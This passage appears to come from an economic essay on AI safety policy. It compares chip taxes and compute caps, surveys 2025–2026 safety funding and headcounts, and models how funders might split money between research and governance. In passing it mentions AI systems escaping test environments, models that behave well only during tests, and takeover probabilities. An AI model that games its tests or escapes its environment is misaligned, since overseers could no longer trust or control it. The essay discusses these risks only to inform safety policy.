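| None | 8 million | 12 million | 10% | –$240 billion |
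| Tax of $20,000 | 4 million | 8 million | 5% | –$30 billion |
| Tax of $30,000 | 2 million | 6 million | 0 | $170 billion |
| Cap of 6 million | 6 million | 6 million | 0 | $210 billion |

The $20,000 tax leads to 6 million chips on average, but to more than is safe when demand is high. A $30,000 tax is safe, but when demand is low it keeps developers from using 4 million chips that would have done no harm. The cap avoids both problems. Uncertainty about the threshold is a reason for caution under either policy, but the cap is better because officials are also unsure about demand and a small mistake can be disastrous.

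It is not known whether AI risk has such a threshold. Gan assumes something close to one, with three-quarters of the danger arriving in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. If the danger instead rises gradually with computing power, the argument for a tax applies again.

The government could auction permits for the 6 million chips. The permits would sell for $10,000 each when demand was low and $30,000 when it was high, raising $60 billion or $180 billion. A tax of $30,000 per chip would raise the same amounts, so choosing a cap over a tax needn't reduce the research fund's revenue.

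Letting developers trade the permits is riskier. *Prices vs. Quantities vs. Tradable Quantities*, which extends Weitzman's analysis, finds that fixed limits can work better than tradable ones when the regulated goods aren't perfect substitutes. Tons of carbon dioxide are close to perfect substitutes, but chips may not be. If three developers each held permits for 2 million chips and one bought the other two's permits, the total number of chips would stay the same, but the buyer could train a much more powerful system than any of the three could have before. A fixed limit on each developer would prevent this.

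A cap on chips also loosens as algorithms improve. If developers tripled what they got from each chip every year, the 6 million chips would do the work of 18 million after one year. Officials would have to keep lowering the cap, or base the limit on what systems can do.

### Waiting when the damage is permanent

Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly society should adopt a technology with large benefits and large possible costs. According to Jones's summary, they showed in a 2024 paper that delaying adoption can be best if the costs are irreversible.

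Suppose a new kind of AI would bring benefits of $200 billion a year for 20 years, but has a 10 percent chance of being dangerous. A year of testing would reveal which it is. Leaving out discounting, waiting gives a 90 percent chance of 19 years of benefits, worth $3.42 trillion on average. The value of adopting it immediately depends on whether people can undo the mistake:

- If a dangerous system does $500 billion of damage before people withdraw it, immediate adoption is worth $3.55 trillion, so waiting is a mistake.
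- If it does $5 trillion of damage that nobody can reverse, immediate adoption is worth $3.1 trillion, so waiting is better.

Delaying an AI system by a year is valuable only because someone uses the time to learn. A chip tax might delay the system by a few weeks, but it doesn't require the developer to run the tests or to stop if the results are bad. An approval rule like the one Guerreiro and colleagues propose requires both.

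### Keeping the revenue and replacing the price

In Gan's model, spending the revenue does far more good than the tax. If a developer spends $100 on chips, including a 25 percent tax, it gets $80 worth of chips and the government gets $20. If the government spends that $20 on untaxed chips for safety research, and the developer uses 5 percent of its own chips for safety, the share of computing power used for safety research rises from 5 to 24 percent. That is close to the 25 percent share at which the risk from racing falls to about 54 percent. Sharing the publicly funded findings among developers might lower the risk further, though probably not to the 4 percent that a common rule would achieve.

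The case for subsidizing research therefore still holds for AI, provided the money goes to work that companies wouldn't fund themselves. The chip tax is justified mainly as a way to pay for that subsidy. A 5 percent tax would raise about $20 billion a year and do little harm to hospitals and shops. It would also limit the danger Jensen and colleagues describe, that more expensive chips reduce safety work more than they reduce risk.

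A low tax would hardly slow the race, so the pace of development needs a limit that binds every developer. The government would also have to require a minimum amount of safety research. Otherwise, a developer could take the public money, move the chips it already uses for safety research to capabilities research, and leave total safety work almost unchanged. Enforcing both rules would require inspectors who can see how developers use their chips, and the tax revenue could pay the inspectors' salaries.

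## How a corrected model would divide effort between safety research and governance

A 5 percent chip tax could raise about $20 billion a year, and a government would have to divide the money between safety research and governance work. Donors already make this choice with smaller sums. The right division depends largely on whether developers would use the results of safety research without outside pressure, such as the emissions tax in the plant example.

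### What donors, governments and companies spend

Manifund, an online grants platform, lists 13 funders in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Together they expect to give about three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, up from about $570 million to $1.85 billion. These totals count some money twice because one funder gave it through another.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the 2026 figure counts |
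|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Work on catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | "AI resilience", including biological and cyber defence |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A target that Longview no longer publishes |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | An upper limit that also covers other causes |
| Astralis Foundation | Not listed | $100 million | A goal for safety and governance work, mainly in Europe and Asia |
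| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly extinction risk from AI |
| Seven others | $32 million | $138 million | Mostly small grants and academic research |

None of these totals separates research from governance. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder and formerly Open Philanthropy, comes closest. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and starting organisations). The funder expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. The post doesn't name policy work as part of these sums. Subtracting $351 million from Manifund's $409 million wouldn't give the policy budget, because Manifund added up public grant lists that leave out some grants.

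The boundary between safety research and governance is also unclear. A method for checking what a developer's chips are doing, for example, could count as either. In its call for governance research, Coefficient Giving invites technical projects as well as legal analysis and policy reports. The research institute FAR.AI is using part of a $30 million grant package to start a technical governance division, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*.

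There seems to be no comparable total for governments. Several of their known commitments are for research. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has more than £27 million from backers that include companies and donors, and the American programme AI Forge offers university teams about $1.5 million each. Canada and Germany have made a larger commitment to LawZero, worth up to $216 million. Governance spending is harder to find because much of it pays the salaries of officials who also do other work.

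Companies don't report safety spending separately. Epoch AI's breakdown of three AI companies' expenses divides them into computing for research, other computing, staff and everything else. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* puts the developers' joint fund for outside research at more than $10 million since late 2023, and Manifund reports that the fund seems to be winding down. By comparison, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. All the donors' giving for 2026 would cover about 17 days of that spending.

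Older spending figures can be misleading. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put worldwide spending at just over $100 million in 2024, but Coefficient Giving alone committed more than that. The title's three orders of magnitude come from comparing that figure with Jones's estimates. Even so, donors' giving for 2026 is less than a fiftieth of the $100 billion a year that Jones calls easy to justify.

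### How many people do the work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety in 2025 and 500 on governance, policy and advocacy, compared with the same author's 2022 estimates of 300 and 100. The newer totals include company teams and public bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (50 technical and 25 other staff) and the European AI Office (50 people, counted under governance). The author made an intuitive guess for each organisation after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and publications.

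The guesses of staff numbers are probably low for companies. They include 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI. But Zico Kolter, an OpenAI board member, testified in court that about 200 people work on safety at the company, according to The Verge Today's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026). Kolter included the teams that build guardrails, test models and write the specification for how models should behave. Much of this work protects a product already on sale, so the two figures measure different things.

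According to the website Mentat, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, counted 373 people working on safety, or 3.4 percent of staff at the companies covered, but did not define a safety role. If that count replaced the 2025 analysis's figure of 90 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, the technical total would rise from about 600 to nearly 900. But the two counts may cover different companies and different jobs.

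Published work is an even weaker guide. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to sort 378 publications by title and found safety's share rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Finke had missed Anthropic's separate alignment blog, and that companies keep most of their frontier capabilities work secret, so nobody can calculate the true share from what they publish.

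A count of safety staff can also miss work that continues after a team is split up. OpenAI has split up the group that assessed catastrophic risks and moved its biological and cyber specialists into the teams that build the systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* gives the argument that engineers who could act on a central team's warnings may not read them. A regulator that required a minimum number of safety staff would therefore learn little about how much safety work a company did.

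### A model of the division

The following formula is an invented illustration, not a result from any study. It treats safety as a chain with two links, in which researchers must discover a precaution and developers must apply it:

*R* = (1 − *e*^(−*x*)) × (*a* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *e*^(−*y*)))

Here *R* is the share of the removable risk that disappears, *x* is spending on research, *y* is spending on governance, and *a* is the share of developers who would apply a new precaution without pressure. The first unit of research spending yields 63 percent of the possible discoveries, and the second yields another 23 percent. Governance spending gets the remaining developers to apply the precaution with the same diminishing returns.

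If the budget is 2 units and no developer would act unprompted, the best choice is to split it evenly between research and governance. One unit of research finds 63 percent of the precautions, one unit of governance gets 63 percent of developers to use them, and together they remove 40 percent of the risk. Spending everything on research would remove none of the risk, because nobody would apply the findings.

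If half of developers would act anyway, the best division is about 1.35 units for research and 0.65 for governance. Governance now has only the other half to win over, while every discovery gets some use immediately. Starting from an even division, a little more research removes about 2.6 times as much risk as the same amount of extra governance. Moving money to research narrows that gap until the two are equally valuable, which happens when

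*x* − *y* = ln(1/(1 − *a*))

The gap between the two budgets grows as more developers adopt precautions on their own. When more than about 86 percent of developers do, the whole budget should go to research.

Some safety research also makes AI more capable, as RLHF did. If this effect adds back 10 percent of the removable risk for each unit of research, the best division moves to about 1.16 and 0.84. Each additional unit of research brings less benefit but the same harm, so the last part of the research budget would reduce risk more if it went to governance.

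| Case | Research | Governance | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No developer acts unprompted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 40% |
| Half act unprompted | 1.35 | 0.65 | 55% |
| Half act unprompted, and research does some harm | 1.16 | 0.84 | 42%, after subtracting the harm |

In the last case, a funder who kept the old division would still remove 41 percent of the risk, and adjusting it would add only about one percentage point. Choosing research with no harmful side effect would add more than 12 points. The choice of projects can therefore matter much more than the exact division, as long as neither budget is close to zero.

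The headcount of 600 and 500 corresponds to 1.09 and 0.91 units. That division would be best if there were no harmful spillovers and about one developer in six acted unprompted. The match is not evidence that the field has the right balance, because the units are invented and one person's work does not produce a fixed amount of progress.

### When one kind of work replaces the other

Two kinds of work are complements when more of one makes the other more valuable. Research and governance are complements in the formula unless every developer would adopt the results of safety research unprompted. If none would, one unit of governance removes 25 percent of the risk after half a unit of research, but 49 percent after one and a half units, because the extra research gives developers more to adopt.

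The relationship changes if governance can reduce the risk without any new discovery, for example by forbidding the most dangerous systems. In the simplest version, each kind of work removes a fraction of whatever risk the other has left:

*R* = 1 − *e*^(−*x*) × *e*^(−*y*)

If research and governance are substitutes and equally effective, a budget of two units removes 86 percent of the risk however a funder divides it. If a unit of governance did as much as 1.2 units of research, the funder should spend the whole budget on governance, which would remove 91 percent. A funder should pay for both if they are complements, but only for the more effective one if they are substitutes.

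Real limits on development partly replace safety research and partly make it more useful. A slower pace prevents some danger directly, which leaves less for research to prevent. But it also gives researchers more time to learn, which makes delay worthwhile in Gan's model of the race. Funding a limit on pace while cutting research would waste much of the delay.

Research can replace governance by making precautions cheap enough that developers adopt them willingly, which raises *a*. RLHF spread this way, without a law requiring it. Governance can also replace public research funding, because a company that has to meet a standard may pay for the research itself. Tsoy's result on minimum standards gives this some support, though not for research into catastrophes. In an earlier model by Laufer et al., a weak standard can backfire, but Tsoy attributes this partly to how that model represents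 competition and the cost of safety.

A commenter on Finke's post makes the more hostile argument that the world would be slightly safer if AI companies had no safety teams. The commenter claims that the teams do nothing to prevent extinction and make it harder to persuade governments to shut the companies down. If so, safety research inside companies would reduce the value of governance work. The argument depends on the teams accomplishing nothing, and it doesn't apply to researchers who work elsewhere and publish unwelcome findings.

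### Adding the race, hidden information and missing substitutes

The other ways in which AI differs from climate change alter the terms of the formula. In each row below except the second, half of developers would act unprompted:

| Situation | Research | Governance | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1.35 | 0.65 | 55% |
| Safer systems cost more, so only a fifth act unprompted | 1.11 | 0.89 | 45% |
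| Companies already pay for one unit of the research | 0.85 | 1.15 | 71% |
| Inspectors miss half of the developers who break the rules | 1.55 | 0.45 | 47% |
| Faster racing cancels 30% of every gain in safety | 1.35 | 0.65 | 38% |

AI has no clean substitute, and if safer systems cost more or do less, fewer developers will choose them unprompted. The best division of effort then shifts toward governance. Research that could produce a good substitute should still get some funding, even if it will probably fail, because success would remove the need for much of this governance.

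The third row shows why a donor should consider what companies will do anyway. If companies already pay for one unit of research, a donor who ignores this and pays for another 1.35 units will spend too much on research, which is already fairly well funded. The donor's research money should go to work that companies won't fund, such as ways to detect a model that behaves well only during tests, and more of the rest should go to governance.

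Hidden information makes rules less effective, because inspectors can't tell who is following them. The better response is to pay for verification before more rules, rather than shift money to research. Perfect inspection would be worth up to 0.40 units of the budget, nearly as much as everything the funder would otherwise spend on governance. Voluntary disclosure isn't a dependable alternative. AI companies' average score on a transparency index fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

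Companies, as well as governments, can carry out inspections. Manifund describes a prize of $5 million to $20 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund for frontier developers that start inspecting one another under independent supervision. The inspections would look for security failures before release, including systems that could escape from their test environments. The prize is very small compared with a frontier developer's budget, so it seems more likely to help companies that already want inspections than to persuade those that don't.

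Racing shrinks every gain by the same proportion, so the best division in the last row doesn't change. The 30 percent reduction is close to the effect in Gan's model, where developers respond to safer systems by moving faster. A common rule that stopped this response would be worth up to 0.76 units, more than the entire governance budget in the starting case. If the rule cost 0.2 units, the funder could remove 51 percent of the risk instead of 38 percent. These figures probably understate the rule's value, since it would also slow developers directly.

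Anthropic's plans show why paying to persuade one company to slow down is a poor substitute for a rule that applies to all of them. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's share prospectus includes Amodei's condition that the rest of the industry must slow down too. Anthropic also has about $131 billion on hand, so a research grant would give it little reason to slow down alone.

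### The case for putting research first

Rules cannot make developers use safety methods that nobody has invented, so in the formula, spending everything on governance removes no risk. In the OpenAI Foundation's announcement that he was joining its board, Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, wrote that "alignment remains a difficult technical problem." If he is right, a government could pass an ambitious safety law and still have no way to make a very capable system safe.

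Some of the largest grants reflect a similar view. Coefficient Giving's biggest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will expand alignment research. The funder also gave $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Neither project would make much sense if the main precautions were already known and only needed enforcing.

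Supporters of governance can answer that some rules don't need a technical solution. A limit on the size of training runs works even if nobody knows how to align the systems it prevents. This is convincing for a pause, but a pause has to end eventually, and the danger will be the same when it does if researchers have discovered nothing in the meantime. Research is therefore needed more if a government can slow development for only a year or two than if it can do so indefinitely.

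Christiano's choice also complicates the division into two camps. He joined the board to help its safety committee oversee OpenAI, which is governance work, and he previously worked on safety standards in government. Someone can believe the technical problem is hard and still think the next useful step is to have technically skilled people supervise developers.

### The case for putting governance first

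The opposing argument is that developers already neglect precautions they know about. Dahlgren, who thinks political will is the bottleneck, quotes Buck Shlegeris of the research organisation Redwood Research. Shlegeris used to believe that preventing AI from pursuing the wrong goals would require some brilliant insight. He now describes about 40 measures, none of which seems very hard, that together would probably deal with most of the problem. Dahlgren also reports that Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at 40 percent. The two views are consistent if he expects developers to leave many of the measures undone.

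The physicist Max Tegmark reaches a similar conclusion by pointing to the lack of a regulator. In an interview that Dahlgren quotes, he puts the chance of losing control above 90 percent if companies can legally release superintelligence without approval from something like the US Food and Drug Administration. Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantmaking, lists speed limits, data centre certification, liability laws and off-switches among his priorities. But he also supports technical safety specifications and controls built into hardware, so the governance he favours requires research too.

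There is good evidence that precautions go unused. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven experts graded nine companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai had no published safety framework, and xAI had no procedure linking its danger thresholds to release decisions. A company could fix any of these failings without a scientific discovery.

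Developers sometimes have a good reason to skip a precaution. In its answers to the index's survey, OpenAI said it had not tested GPT-5.5 by training it to excel at dangerous tasks. The company had run such tests on a model that anyone could download and retrain, but considered them unnecessary for one that it kept on its own computers. That distinction is reasonable as long as nobody steals the model. Requiring the same test for every system could take up scarce staff time while reducing little risk.

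The index also supports the case for safety research. Existential safety was the weakest of its six categories, and no company scored above a D+. Panel members called the companies' efforts there "entirely inadequate" and objected that finding dangerous behaviour doesn't prevent it. If they are right, a company that used every method now available would still be unsafe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several panel members share its concerns. The grades should therefore be treated with caution, but the missing frameworks and weakened pledges are matters of public record.

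Shlegeris and Christiano may have different systems in mind. Forty known measures could control AI agents of roughly human ability but do little about a system that far surpasses its supervisors. The funder's decision then depends on how much of the relevant knowledge already exists. If half of developers would act unprompted and the known measures made up 80 percent of that knowledge, the best division of a two-unit budget would be 0.54 units for research and 1.46 for governance. If the known measures made up only 20 percent, the best division would be 1.24 for research and 0.76 for governance. Neither man has given such a percentage. Even at 80 percent, research should receive more than a quarter of the budget, and governance should receive all of it only if at least 93 percent of the knowledge already existed.

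### Time, people and the chance of a law

A shorter deadline favours whichever work can produce results first. In a case where 63 percent of the useful precautions are known and half of developers would act unprompted, the best division is 0.85 units for research and 1.15 for governance. If half of the new research would arrive too late, the best division moves to 0.60 and 1.40, because governance can still spread the known precautions. But laws are slow too, and the audits that Illinois will require, for instance, don't start until 2028. If half of the governance work would also arrive too late, the best division is 0.80 and 1.20, close to the original.

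How soon work produces results therefore affects choices within each budget as well as the split between them. With a two-year deadline, a funder might prefer agreements that companies can sign immediately and tests of known safeguards. With ten years, basic research and new public institutions become more attractive. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for transformative AI within the next few years, while its other teams diversify their work over longer periods. Coefficient Giving also argues that organisations need time to hire and plan, so a dollar received now does more good than one received in two years.

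Money is growing faster than the workforce. Donors' expected giving more than tripled between 2025 and 2026, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports annual growth of about 21 percent in technical staff and about 30 percent in other staff. Some of the extra money pays for computers or for several years of work. But Coefficient Giving says there are more promising projects than people to do them, and that its own impact is limited mainly by its staff's time. A large new grant may simply move a researcher from one safety organisation to another, or raise their salary.

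The two kinds of work also need different people, because machine learning researchers and lawyers can't usually do each other's jobs. Fellowships for newcomers mostly train researchers, which may leave governance short of staff even when it has money. How much that matters depends again on how many developers act unprompted. If only half a unit of governance work could be staffed, spending the rest on research would lose less than one percentage point of risk reduction when half of developers act unprompted, and about nine points when none do. In the second case, a funder should be willing to pay heavily to train and recruit policy staff. Coefficient Giving has hired Caleb Watney to build a team for American AI policy, and its technical grants pay for training as well as research.

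A governance campaign may also end in a veto, as the campaign for California's SB 1047 did. In the formula, a 50 percent chance that a law fails has the same effect as inspectors missing half of the violations, so the best division moves from 1.35 for research and 0.65 for governance to 1.55 and 0.45. If the chance of success were below about 16 percent, the whole budget should go to research. But if no developer would act voluntarily, the budget should still be split equally, however unlikely the law is to pass, because the research would go unused without it.

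These calculations treat the chance of success as fixed, although the main purpose of a campaign is to raise it. They also assume that work on a law is worthless if the law doesn't pass, which is too pessimistic for some of that work. Inspectors' tools and a tested draft of a safety standard would still be useful for a voluntary agreement, or for a legislature that changed its mind after an accident. A funder who doubts that a law will pass soon can therefore move money within governance, from lobbying for one bill to developing tools and standards that several possible laws would need.
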